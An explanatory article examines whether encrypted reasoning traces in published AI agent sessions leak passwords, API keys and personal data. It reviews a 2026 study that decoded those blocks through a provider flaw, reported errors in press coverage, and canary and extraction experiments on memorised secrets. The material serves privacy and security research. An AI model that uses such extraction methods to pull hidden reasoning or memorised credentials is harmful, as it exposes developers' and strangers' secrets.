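# Can an AI model's reasoning reveal secrets that were never in the visible conversation?

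## Where a secret in a model's reasoning can come from

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The companies that run the best-known models hide this reasoning from users but send them an encrypted copy of it, which ends up in files that people save and sometimes publish. In 2026 researchers recovered text from such copies and found passwords, access keys and personal details, some of which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Those secrets could have come from several different sources, and how much the owner of a leaked key has to worry depends on which one it came from.

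Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI for having a model write and edit software, save every session to a folder on the developer's machine. Since April 2026 developers have been able to upload these files unchanged to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) lists debugging, benchmarking and training data among the uses. The site's documentation, *Agent Traces*, warns that the files can include secrets, private code and personal data, and advises people to review them before sharing.

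So the developer runs a cleaning tool such as opentraces, which scans every field of a session and replaces the secrets it detects with a marker. Its makers acknowledge that no redaction is perfect. The developer reads the cleaned file, finds no key, and uploads it.

The file still contains something the developer could not check. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a log of this kind to look for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character "signature" but no text. Suppose somebody decodes the string in the published file, and the reasoning inside it contains an API key, the password-like code that a program sends to an online service to prove it has permission to use the service.

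The visible conversation is what a reader of the session record can see: the user's messages, the model's replies and any displayed tool results. The reasoning trace is the text the model wrote while working towards its answers. A reasoning-only item is a sensitive value, like the key in this example, that appears in the reasoning trace but nowhere else in the record.

### What a model draws on when it writes

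A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again. In symbols, each new token xₜ comes from the distribution

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens already there and θ stands for the model's weights.

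A large model's weights are many billions of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. During training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's output is wrong. Ordinary use afterwards does not change the weights, so they are the same for every user. They cannot contain anything written after the training cutoff, the date on which the developer stopped adding data.

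The tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the context, meaning all the text the model has been given in the session, whether or not the user can see it. The context often begins with system instructions from whoever built the application, followed by the messages and replies. On many recent models, it also includes the reasoning from earlier turns, so a password that the model wrote into its reasoning early in a session can still be in the context an hour later.

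Everything a model writes comes from its weights, its context and random sampling. A key in a reasoning trace may be copied from the context or from training data that the weights can reproduce. It may also be invented, because the weights capture what keys generally look like and random sampling can fill in the rest.

An agent's context contains far more than a chat's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. The model writes a request such as "open this file", the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and it opens a settings file containing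 a password, the password enters the context even though the developer never typed it.

### Why providers hide reasoning and still hand out a copy

A reasoning trace is ordinary generated text. The model puts its scratch work in a separate channel, a convention it learns in training (*What is reasoning*, 2026). The trace can be much longer than the visible answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), a user asks o4-mini for a joke and sees a one-line reply, but 128 of the response's 148 tokens are reasoning. For harder problems, OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands.

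OpenAI hid these tokens from the start. Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that when OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, customers paid for them without seeing them. In its 2025 guide, OpenAI gives safety as the reason and offers users summaries. Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking*, a help article, that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of a better one. This reason is commercial, but it is also protective, since a model trained this way can pick up abilities without the safeguards that came with them.

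According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, a separate model writes the summary that users see instead, and many newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. A summary could easily leave out a key that appears in the full reasoning, so reading it is a poor way to check for secrets. Hiding the raw reasoning is a provider's choice rather than a technical necessity. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who run its downloadable models can return the full text.

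The encrypted copy exists because the provider's server doesn't always keep the conversation between requests. The developer's program stores the transcript and sends all of it back each time. When an agent needs to look something up, the model stops partway through its response and the program fetches the result. The model must then continue from where it stopped, with the reasoning that led to the lookup still available. Google's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted copy to a "save state".

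Another reason is that some of OpenAI's customers have rules that bar it from storing their data. OpenAI sends these customers the reasoning encrypted, decrypts it in memory when they send it back, and discards it after producing the next response. It now returns the encrypted copy by default whenever it isn't storing the response. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), describes this as the provider handing its hidden state to the customer in a form the customer can't read or alter, then reading it again later.

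The developer's program saves these blocks in the session file, so anyone who uploads the file uploads the blocks too. Google, at least, sets no expiry date on its blocks, which it calls signatures, and tells developers they can store them and resume a conversation later. A cleaning tool that looks for keys can't find one inside encrypted text. Anthropic says its thinking blocks can contain private information that nobody sees when inspecting a transcript. On several of its newest models, only the account that produced a block, or a linked account, can now use it.

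### Three things that go by the name of memory

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which scanned published agent sessions, offers two explanations for items that appeared only in the reasoning. They may have come "from the model's memory", or they may have remained in the encrypted block after the user scrubbed the visible text. The first explanation is ambiguous because people use "memory" to mean at least three things.

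A secret in a model's reasoning can come from the model's weights, where training put it before the session began. Every copy of the model then contains the secret. A stranger using the same model could in principle extract it, and cleaning up one session file would not prevent that.

"Memory" can also mean the context, as when people say that a chatbot "remembers" what they told it ten minutes ago. This memory belongs to a single session. After the session ends, only the saved record of it remains, including the encrypted reasoning.

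A secret can also come from a memory file, where an agent saves notes to read in later sessions. For example, an agent might save a test server's password in March and load it again in May. The program has to copy the note into the context before the model can use it. To someone reading the May session, though, a secret from the file can look just like one from the weights, because it appears in the reasoning even though nobody typed it and no displayed tool result contains it.

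The paper's phrase most naturally means the model's weights, but it could also mean a memory file. The difference matters because a password in a memory file probably belongs to the developer who ran the session and may well still work, whereas a key from the weights more likely belongs to someone with no connection to that developer.

### Five possible sources

Even with "memory" sorted out, the two explanations don't cover everything. A reasoning-only item could come from any of these:

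- Visible text that somebody deleted later can survive in the reasoning, which makes it a residual secret. For example, a user pastes a database password into a message, the model repeats it while planning the next step, and a cleaning tool then blanks out the message and leaves the encrypted block as it was.
- Hidden context, meaning text the model received but the session record does not show, can contain the value. For example, the maker of an application writes an access code into the system instructions and tells the model never to reveal it.
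- Training data can contain it, in which case the item is a memorised secret that the model reproduces from its weights. For example, a programmer leaves a key in public code, a developer collects that code for training, and the key comes out again years later when the model works on something similar.
- The model can make the value up, and the result is an invented secret. For example, a model drafting a settings file fills in a string with the right prefix and the right length that no service ever issued.
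- Whoever reconstructs the reasoning from the encrypted block can introduce a copying error. For example, the visible conversation contains a key ending in 8B, the reconstruction has it ending in 88, and a search of the visible conversation for the altered key finds nothing.

Secrets may remain in a model's reasoning after a customer removes them from the conversation, and Anthropic already plans for this. In its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, it tells customers who remove secrets from a conversation's history to also remove every thinking block after the first place the secrets appear. The instruction makes sense only if later reasoning may have repeated them.

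A model may simply invent a secret, which is easy to underestimate because a made-up key looks as convincing as a real one. The usual term is hallucination, which Bengio and colleagues use for false or misleading output that a model presents as fact. Green encountered it when trying to extract the providers' system instructions from GPT and Claude models. The interface Green used included no such instructions, but the models produced plausible ones.

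A copying error can make a key from the visible conversation look like a secret that was never there. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* acknowledges that its reconstructions could not be completely verified without the original text. Even a low error rate matters, because keys are long and have to be exactly right. If, for illustration, a reconstruction got each character right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a 40-character key would come out intact with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%, so roughly one key in 25 would contain a mistake. An exact-match search can also make a key look new if the visible conversation splits it across two lines.

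Some secrets have more than one possible source. If a developer's key was in public code used for training, and the agent also opens the file containing it during the session, the model could have gotten the key from either its weights or its context. The reasoning trace alone may not show which.

### Credentials and personal details

Keys, passwords and access tokens are credentials, which give access to whoever holds them. A live credential is one that still grants access. Its owner can rotate it by cancelling it and issuing a new one, after which all copies of the old one stop working.

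Personal details are harder to change after a leak. Nobody can change their date of birth, and moving house is a drastic response to a leaked address. Taking down the published file limits further copying but doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. A few details are easier to change, such as a payment card number, which the bank can replace.

The two kinds also differ when the model has made the value up. An invented key is almost certainly useless, since no service issued it. An invented name and street address may happen to belong to a real person, and a reader can't easily tell that the model made them up.

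## What a scan of published agent sessions found

The 64 reasoning-only items come from a scan of 6,708 agent sessions that people had put online. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) collected sessions from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept only those that still carried encrypted reasoning. The researchers could read this reasoning because of a flaw in the providers' systems, which the providers have since fixed.

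The study was observational and the researchers planted no secrets of their own, so they could count what was in the reasoning but didn't know what a session had looked like before its owner published it.

### From 315,320 blocks to 704 items

The sessions contained 315,320 blocks of reasoning, about 47 per session. The researchers describe the sessions as the work of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but 237,209 of the blocks came from GPT models and the other 78,111 from Claude models. Gemini models therefore seem to have contributed nothing to the counts that follow.

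Language models labelled the blocks in two passes. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, read every block, listed anything that should stay private, and assigned each item to one of a fixed set of types, such as passwords, postal addresses and file paths. It flagged 27,165 blocks, or 8.6% of the total, and listed 76,778 items in them.

The scan flagged about 16% of the Claude blocks and 6% of the GPT blocks. This is weak evidence that Claude models leak more, because the sessions came from different people doing different work, and longer blocks are more likely to contain something sensitive.

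The first pass caught mostly noise. The researchers designed it to miss as little as possible, so it also flagged dummy keys, setting names with no value attached, and test data. About 87% of the items were technical identifiers, a broad group that includes file paths, web addresses and internal reference numbers.

A second labeller then decided which items were genuine. An API key counted if it matched a real service's format and the rest of it looked random. A password counted if it was a specific string for logging in to a named service or device. The labeller judged 6,950 blocks and found at least one genuine item in 1,028 of them, or about 15%.

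The researchers write that the second pass re-labelled each flagged item, but its 6,950 blocks are only about a quarter of the 27,165 that the first pass flagged. If the rest were never re-labelled, the later counts are probably too low.

The 1,028 blocks make up 0.3% of all the reasoning in the scan, but 328 of the 6,708 sessions, or 4.9%, had at least one real item in their reasoning. The percentage of sessions is more useful to somebody about to upload one, since a single block is enough to leak a key.

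Those blocks contained 2,194 real items. Models repeat themselves, so merging identical values reduced the count to 941. The researchers then excluded sessions from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what agents can do, because some benchmarks give the model a made-up person's details. That left 704 distinct items from genuine user sessions.

Dropping the benchmarks removed all nine payment card numbers and 39 of the 72 passwords, but only seven of the 69 API keys. The researchers point out that people can expose their own keys while running benchmarks, so some of the removed items may have been genuine.

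### The 64 items that appeared only in the reasoning

Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the session. The other 64, about 9%, appeared only in the reasoning.

| Kind of item | Genuine user sessions | Reasoning-only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| API keys | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Access tokens | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Private keys | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| **All credentials** | **126** | **16** | **13%** |
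| Names | 130 | 4 | 3% |
| Postal addresses | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| Email addresses | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Dates of birth | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Phone numbers and government IDs | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| **All personal details** | **204** | **13** | **6%** |
| File and repository paths | 279 | 24 | 9% |
| Web addresses | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| Internal, account and session identifiers | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| IP addresses | 6 | 0 | 0% |
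| **All technical identifiers** | **351** | **30** | **9%** |
| **Other** | **23** | **5** | **22%** |
| **Total** | **704** | **64** | **9%** |

Only a quarter of the 64 items are credentials. The largest group, with 24 items, is file and repository paths, which give a file's location on a computer or in a collection of code. A path can reveal a username or the name of a secret project, but it doesn't give anyone access. A model can also easily produce a new path by joining a folder name from one part of the session to a file name from another.

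The count includes 279 file paths, even though the instructions for the second labeller list file paths among the things to throw out. Under the same instructions, the labeller keeps a whole group of values if any one of them is a real secret, which may explain why the paths were included. Leaving them out hardly changes the overall share of reasoning-only items, which is then 9.4% (40 of 425).

API keys matter more, and 11 of the 62 were reasoning-only, about twice the overall rate. This is roughly the pattern to expect if people had run cleaning tools before uploading, because such tools are good at spotting strings with a known prefix and length but much worse at spotting passwords that look like ordinary words. Consistent with this, only two of the 33 passwords were reasoning-only.

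However, copying errors could produce the same pattern, because a model has more chances to get a character wrong in a long random string than in a short password. The private keys are slight evidence against this explanation, since they are often even longer and all seven also appeared in the visible text, but seven is too few to rely on.

These shares are also hard to interpret because the table counts items, not sessions. The 11 keys could have come from 11 developers or from one developer with 11 keys in a settings file. If one or two sessions supplied most of them, the difference between 18% and 9% would mean very little.

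### Two explanations, neither of them tested

The researchers say, in both the body of the paper and an appendix, that the 64 items may have been "silently introduced" from memory or may have stayed "trapped in the encrypted payload" after a clean-up. They don't estimate how many items each explanation accounts for, and the counts don't show which is more likely.

A test would have needed information from outside the reasoning. For instance, if a user had scrubbed a key, the visible text might contain a redaction marker in its place. The researchers don't report searching for such markers or trying to get the same keys from the same models in a fresh session.

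The paper didn't need to do this for its argument, which is that cleaning the visible text leaves the reasoning untouched. That is true whether a key appears in both places or only in the reasoning. The paper states that the 9% "is not the central concern". If every user had removed everything sensitive from the visible text, all 62 API keys would still have been in the reasoning.

In the scan, the researchers noticed that agents often restate secrets in their reasoning when a user asks them to clean up a conversation. This makes the scrubbing explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the 64 arose that way.

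One example the researchers print, from a session with Claude Opus 4.7, supports the memory explanation. While trying to work out which database a program connects to, the model writes that "per memory" the database should be at a particular IP address. Training probably didn't teach the model the address of one developer's server, so a note saved in a memory file is the likelier source. The researchers don't identify this example as one of the 64, and it probably isn't, since none of the six IP addresses they counted appeared only in the reasoning.

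Items outside the 64 could also have come from the weights, because the researchers checked whether a value appeared anywhere in the visible text, not whether it appeared there first. Suppose a model reproduces a key from its training data while planning, then writes it into a settings file. The key is now in the visible record, so it counts among the 640 even though nobody gave it to the model. The scan could miss invented secrets in the same way. How often this happened is unknown, so 64 isn't an upper limit on the number of secrets that came from outside the session.

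### Reasons to doubt the count

Another language model reconstructed the reasoning, so some of the 64 may be copying errors. Length comparisons suggest that the reconstructions were nearly complete, but a matching length doesn't rule out wrong characters.

Copying errors alone could explain why the researchers found 11 of the 62 API keys that didn't match the visible text. Suppose all 62 keys had been in that text, and that each was 100 characters long and appeared once in the reasoning. If the reconstruction got two characters in a thousand wrong, independently of each other, each key would survive intact with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, and about 11 keys would fail to match. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real error rate or the lengths of the keys.

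Repetition makes this worse because the merging step joins only identical values. If the reconstruction copied a key correctly in one block and wrongly in another, the key would count as two, one of them found only in the reasoning.

It is also unclear what the researchers searched. In one place they describe the 64 as values that appear nowhere else in the "raw session", and in another as absent from the "parsed visible trace". These could differ, because the raw file holds everything the developer's program saved, while a parsed version might drop part of it, such as a long tool result. If the search covered only a parsed version, some of the 64 could appear in plain text elsewhere in the file. They don't say in either place whether the search allowed for small differences such as line breaks.

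The second labeller had instructions to answer "real" when torn. This is sensible in a security audit, where missing a real key is worse than including a fake one. But it is a particular problem for the 64, because the mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over the 704 items.

A real key usually comes from a source such as a file the agent opened, so it tends to appear in the visible text too, whereas a key the model made up while planning may appear only in the reasoning. If 5% of the 704 items, about 35, were made-up keys of this kind, they would be a minor error in the total but more than half of the 64 items found only in the reasoning.

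The second labeller could not have caught most invented values, because its instructions were to judge a value by its form. It could reject obvious dummies, like "password123" or a key whose characters run in alphabetical order, but a made-up string with the right prefix and random-looking characters after it would pass.

Judging by form also meant ignoring whether a credential worked. The labeller was instructed to disregard any statement that a key had expired, had been revoked, or was just for testing. Anywhere from none to all of the 16 reasoning-only credentials could therefore have been live.

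The researchers deleted the secrets as soon as they had counted them, understandably, since the passwords belonged to strangers. As a result, nobody can now go back and check, or use the 16 credentials as test cases. Outsiders also can't simply repeat the scan, because the flaw has been closed.

The researchers describe their search as non-exhaustive, and it covered only sessions that people had chosen to make public. They expect private logs to contain more secrets, which seems likely because people have less reason to be careful with a file they don't plan to share. But if scrubbing explains most of the 64 reasoning-only items, the share of such items should be lower in private logs, since people mostly scrub a file because they are about to publish it.

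### Errors in press accounts

Several accounts of the study make the findings sound worse than they were. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces of frontier AI models* (2026) describes all 64 reasoning-only items as credentials, when only 16 were. It also lists "live" OpenAI and Anthropic tokens, although the labelling did not show which ones worked.

In Taiwan, 葉 (2026) made the same mistake in *AI模型「內在思維」漏洞曝光 資安專家揭大廠加密瑕疵*, reporting that the 62 API keys were still valid. The researchers had written that these keys would "still have remained exposed" if users had cleaned up the visible text, which could easily become "still valid" in a retelling. They also invited the confusion by describing one of their examples as containing "live credentials".

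An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that puts the number of exposed items in the thousands. That is just about right if you count every repetition, since the second labeller accepted 2,194 items. Only 941 of them were distinct, including those from benchmarks.

The study's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, gives totals of 367 personal details and 182 credentials. These totals are accurate but can mislead because they include benchmark sessions. Genuine user sessions accounted for 204 of the personal details and 126 of the credentials.

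About 91% of the items from genuine user sessions, including 110 of the 126 credentials, were in the visible text as well, so the developers could have found them by searching their own files. The abstract also leaves out how many of the items were reasoning-only, and it describes developers as unaware of what the encrypted blocks contain. A reader could easily make the mistake of thinking that most of the secrets were invisible to the people who uploaded them.

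## Experiments on whether training stores a secret and reasoning brings it out

If a key found only in a reasoning trace came from the model's weights, training must have stored the exact string, and something in the session must have led the model to write it out. Researchers have studied storage since 2018 by planting fake secrets in training data. More recent studies of how reasoning affects recall have used trivia questions, exam problems and passages from books, but apparently never credentials.

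### How predicting the next token can store an exact string

Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a score called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it:

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next.

Learning grammar and common phrases greatly lowers a model's loss on ordinary prose, but it doesn't help with a random key, because no general pattern predicts the key's next character. The loss on the key falls only if the weights come to link each character to the particular text before it. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, so a model can store a string that is useless for predicting anything else.

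A model that has never seen a particular nine-digit code gives each correct digit a probability of about one in ten, so the whole code has a probability of about one in a billion. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 50%, the model will write the full code about once in 500 attempts. At 90% per digit, it will do so about two times in five.

Repetition makes recall more likely because every copy of the code in the training data pushes the weights in the same direction. Larger models also memorise more, presumably because they have more room for details that matter in only one place. The weights link the code to the text that came before it in training, so the model usually reproduces the code only after similar text. Once it has written the first few digits correctly, they become part of the text that prompts the rest.

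### Planting a secret and ranking it

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the now usual way to measure whether training stores a secret. In an early test, they added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small network on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number.

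Researchers call a fake secret planted in this way a canary. They choose it at random, so a model that gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives almost certainly learned it from the training data.

Carlini and colleagues measured how strongly a model favours a canary with a quantity they called exposure. They had the model assign a probability to every secret they could have planted, sorted the list with the likeliest first, and looked up the rank of the one they did plant:

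exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

If a code ranks 1,000th on the model's list, someone working down the list would find it on the thousandth guess. Without the model, finding it would take an average of 500 million guesses. An exposure of about 1 means the model doesn't help.

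In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". The trained network ranked it first and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117. The other leading candidates were also close to the correct number. A model that has partly memorized a key could therefore write it with a wrong character, and anyone who tried that key would probably conclude the model had made it up.

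A secret with the top rank may still not come out in ordinary use. In the same experiment, the code began with 2, but the network's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who always took the most likely next digit would never have seen the code.

How many times a canary must be repeated before a model memorises it depends heavily on the rest of the training. Four copies were enough for a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs to memorise a canary completely. Carlini and colleagues also trained the model behind Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails, on a billion sequences. In that model, 10,000 copies raised a canary's exposure only to about 10, and a single copy left no measurable trace.

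A key left in a single public file is closer to the Smart Compose case, so a model is unlikely to have stored it. However, the Smart Compose model had only millions of weights, and today's models have many billions.

Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that were already in the data. They used emails from Enron, an American energy company, that a US regulator had released during an investigation. They trained a separate network on each of several employees' emails, then tried to extract ten credit card and social security numbers that the employees had written, and succeeded with three. Each network was small and was trained repeatedly on the same few megabytes of text, so three in ten is weak evidence of the rate for a large commercial model.

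The experiments don't support blaming memorisation on training for too long. In one network, a canary's exposure reached 3 after a single pass through the data, and it stopped rising once the network stopped getting better at predicting new text. Carlini and colleagues also compressed the network's weights to about 0.6 MB, and the canary still ranked first. The compressed weights were roughly a third of the size of the compressed training text, so the network wasn't simply storing a copy of all of it.

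### One attempt or a thousand

Many later studies gave the model one attempt per secret and had it take the most likely token at every step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this method misses a lot of memorization, because real chatbots and agents usually sample tokens at random and people use them many times.

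In one example, a model's most likely token matched the training text for 36 tokens in a row. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so when the model always chose the most likely token, its output departed from the text there and never returned to it. With random sampling, the same model reproduced the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time.

If a model has probability p of writing a string on one attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is

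1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a string on each attempt, the chance that it produces the string at least once in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 90% after about 2,300 attempts. Failing to extract the string in one attempt is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't contain it.

The probability p depends on the text that comes before the key. A key with a 0.1% chance of appearing after the right line of code may have practically no chance in a session about something else. Most of the 315,320 reasoning blocks in the scan of published agent sessions therefore hardly count as attempts at any particular key.

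Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of openly available models, could reproduce Enron emails from its training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 passages and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. When the models always chose the most likely token, the version with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the passages and the one with 12 billion reproduced 3.07%. With random sampling and as many attempts as needed, the figures rose to about 9% and 16%.

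With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by chance, so the researchers ran the same test on emails that the 2.8-billion model had never seen. Given 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. A random key is far harder to produce by chance than an email full of stock phrases, so if a model with no key in its context writes a genuine one, memorisation is by far the most likely explanation.

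These tests make it easier for the model to recall a secret, because they supply the exact text that preceded it in the training data. An agent working on a stranger's project would normally have only similar text.

### When a model learns to copy instead

Counting repetitions is not enough. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted canaries during fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on example inputs and the responses it should give. In this kind of training, the loss covers only the response.

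In one experiment, the model learned to classify messages from bank customers. Each canary was a message with a customer's name attached, and the correct response included a four-digit reference code. In one version, the code also appeared in the input, so the model could copy it. In the other, a marker replaced the code, so the model had to remember each customer's code to respond correctly.

The researchers then hid the code from both models and measured its exposure, which can't exceed 13.3 for four digits. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, median exposure reached that maximum by 16 repetitions when the code was hidden during training. The model trained with the code visible was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions, so it had stored practically nothing even though it had written each secret dozens of times. When the researchers put a different code in the input,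 this model copied the new code every time.

This matters because people train models on agent sessions, which often contain keys. Suppose an agent opens a settings file and repeats a password from it in a reply. A model trained to produce that reply can copy the password from the file, so it doesn't need to memorise it. If a cleaning tool blanks out the file but misses the reply, the model can only get the password right by memorising it. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test agent sessions, but their result suggests that a model could be more likely to memorise a password from a half-cleaned session than from an uncleaned one.

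They also found that a canary's exposure depends on what else is in the data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries in the run appeared four times, but reached the maximum when others appeared more often. This may be because a model that sees many secrets in the same format gets better at storing secrets in that format. If so, models could memorise keys in public code more easily than an isolated canary would suggest, since keys tend to follow a few standard formats.

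How well a model remembers a canary also depends on when the canary appears in training. In a smaller model, moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised its median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8. In some other runs, where the training algorithm made progressively smaller adjustments, later canaries had lower exposure. So an outsider who knows how many times a key appeared online still can't work out how well a given model remembers it.

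### What reasoning adds

A model's reasoning becomes part of its context as it writes, so the model can itself write text that makes a secret more likely to follow. Suppose a key has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing directly after a user's question, but a one-in-ten chance after the exact line of code that preceded it in training. If the model writes that line in its reasoning once in a thousand sessions, the key will appear this way about once in 10,000 sessions, 100 times as often as it would directly after the question.

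Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning improves recall by asking three models factual questions with reasoning on and off, using the same weights both times. Most questions were simple and needed no working out, such as the year somebody entered a hall of fame. Reasoning still helped, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions that a model got right at least once in many attempts.

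Part of the gain did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and this seems to help it recall information stored in its weights. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and on those questions very long filler led to lower accuracy than moderate amounts.

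The rest of the gain came from the content of the reasoning. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers also extracted the related facts from such reasoning traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain.

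It is unclear how far this applies to keys. Listing the first nine kings can lead a model to the tenth, but a random key has no related facts, only the text that surrounded it in training, such as a variable name, a web address or a comment. An agent planning a change to a settings file may well write some of that text in its reasoning. The benefit from extra computation doesn't depend on related facts, so it might apply to keys too, but this is a guess.

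Reasoning also gives a model more chances to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each trace. On one set of questions, traces with only correct facts led to a right answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for traces with at least one false fact. Differences in question difficulty explain some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces on the same question. By the same logic, a model that misremembers the text around a key is more likely to produce a wrong key.

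Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar benefit. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of trivia questions rose from 45.2% to 60.1%. The score of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because the model had stored too little knowledge for reasoning to help much.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B further with reinforcement learning, which reinforced the model's attempts that ended in a correct answer. Its score rose to 70.0%. The reasoning became only slightly longer, and in many of the cases where the training helped, the model stated the right answer earlier.

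Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning, so it matters whether this training also makes them reveal private information. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models this way on about a thousand factual questions containing no email addresses. They then asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 31 of the 200 before the training and 74 afterwards. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from one to ten.

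To check whether the model could be guessing addresses by luck, the researchers made up addresses for 100 fictional employees. In the run they plotted, the model never produced one. That makes luck an unlikely explanation for the real matches, but it doesn't show that the models had stopped inventing addresses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to list any Enron addresses it knew, about 18% of its answers were not in the email collection, and the training didn't change that share.

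This is the recall study closest to the privacy question, since it involves real people's details and exact strings. But DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, so the experiment shows that the training makes stored details easier to extract, but doesn't show whether they appear in a reasoning trace. The Enron emails are also a famous public collection copied in many places, unlike a key in somebody's abandoned project.

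### Exam answers that came before the working

The researchers who scanned the published agent sessions also recovered some hidden reasoning in which a model seems to have used its memory. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, and kept only the traces whose recovered length was within 5% of the length the provider reported. In 9 of the 18 traces left, the model stated the answer before deriving it.

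In one of them, the problem asks for the area of a region in the form a√b, and the answer is a + b. The trace opens with the correct answer, 510. The model then tries to recall the area and writes 225√3/2, followed by a question mark. It finds the correct area, 507√3, only after a proper calculation, which gives 507 + 3 = 510. If the model had silently solved the problem first, it should have had the right area before the total, so the total probably came from its weights.

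This is good evidence that models recall things while reasoning, but weak evidence that they recall keys. The exam problems and their answers had been online since early 2025, most likely in many copies, whereas a leaked key may have appeared in a single file. The researchers also gave the model each problem in full, which is about the strongest cue it could get for recalling the answer.

An exam answer is also much shorter than a key. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, while a random key of 40 letters and digits takes about 238. And a strong model might sometimes work out an exam answer without writing down the calculation, but it can't work out a random key. So one genuine key that was nowhere in the context would be far better evidence of memorisation than nine exam answers.

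The count of nine could also be too low, because a model can recall an answer and still write out a full solution. In an example from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model given only a few keywords from a familiar problem produced the correct answer with a complete chain of reasoning, though the keywords alone probably weren't enough to solve it. Some of the nine Opus traces that look like real derivations could therefore have started from a remembered answer.

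### Whether recall sounds different

A model may also reason differently about text it was trained on. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini 200 passages from books and asked for the next word. Half the passages came from books that earlier research had found in the training data of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and half from books published after May 2025, too late for either model to have been trained on them.

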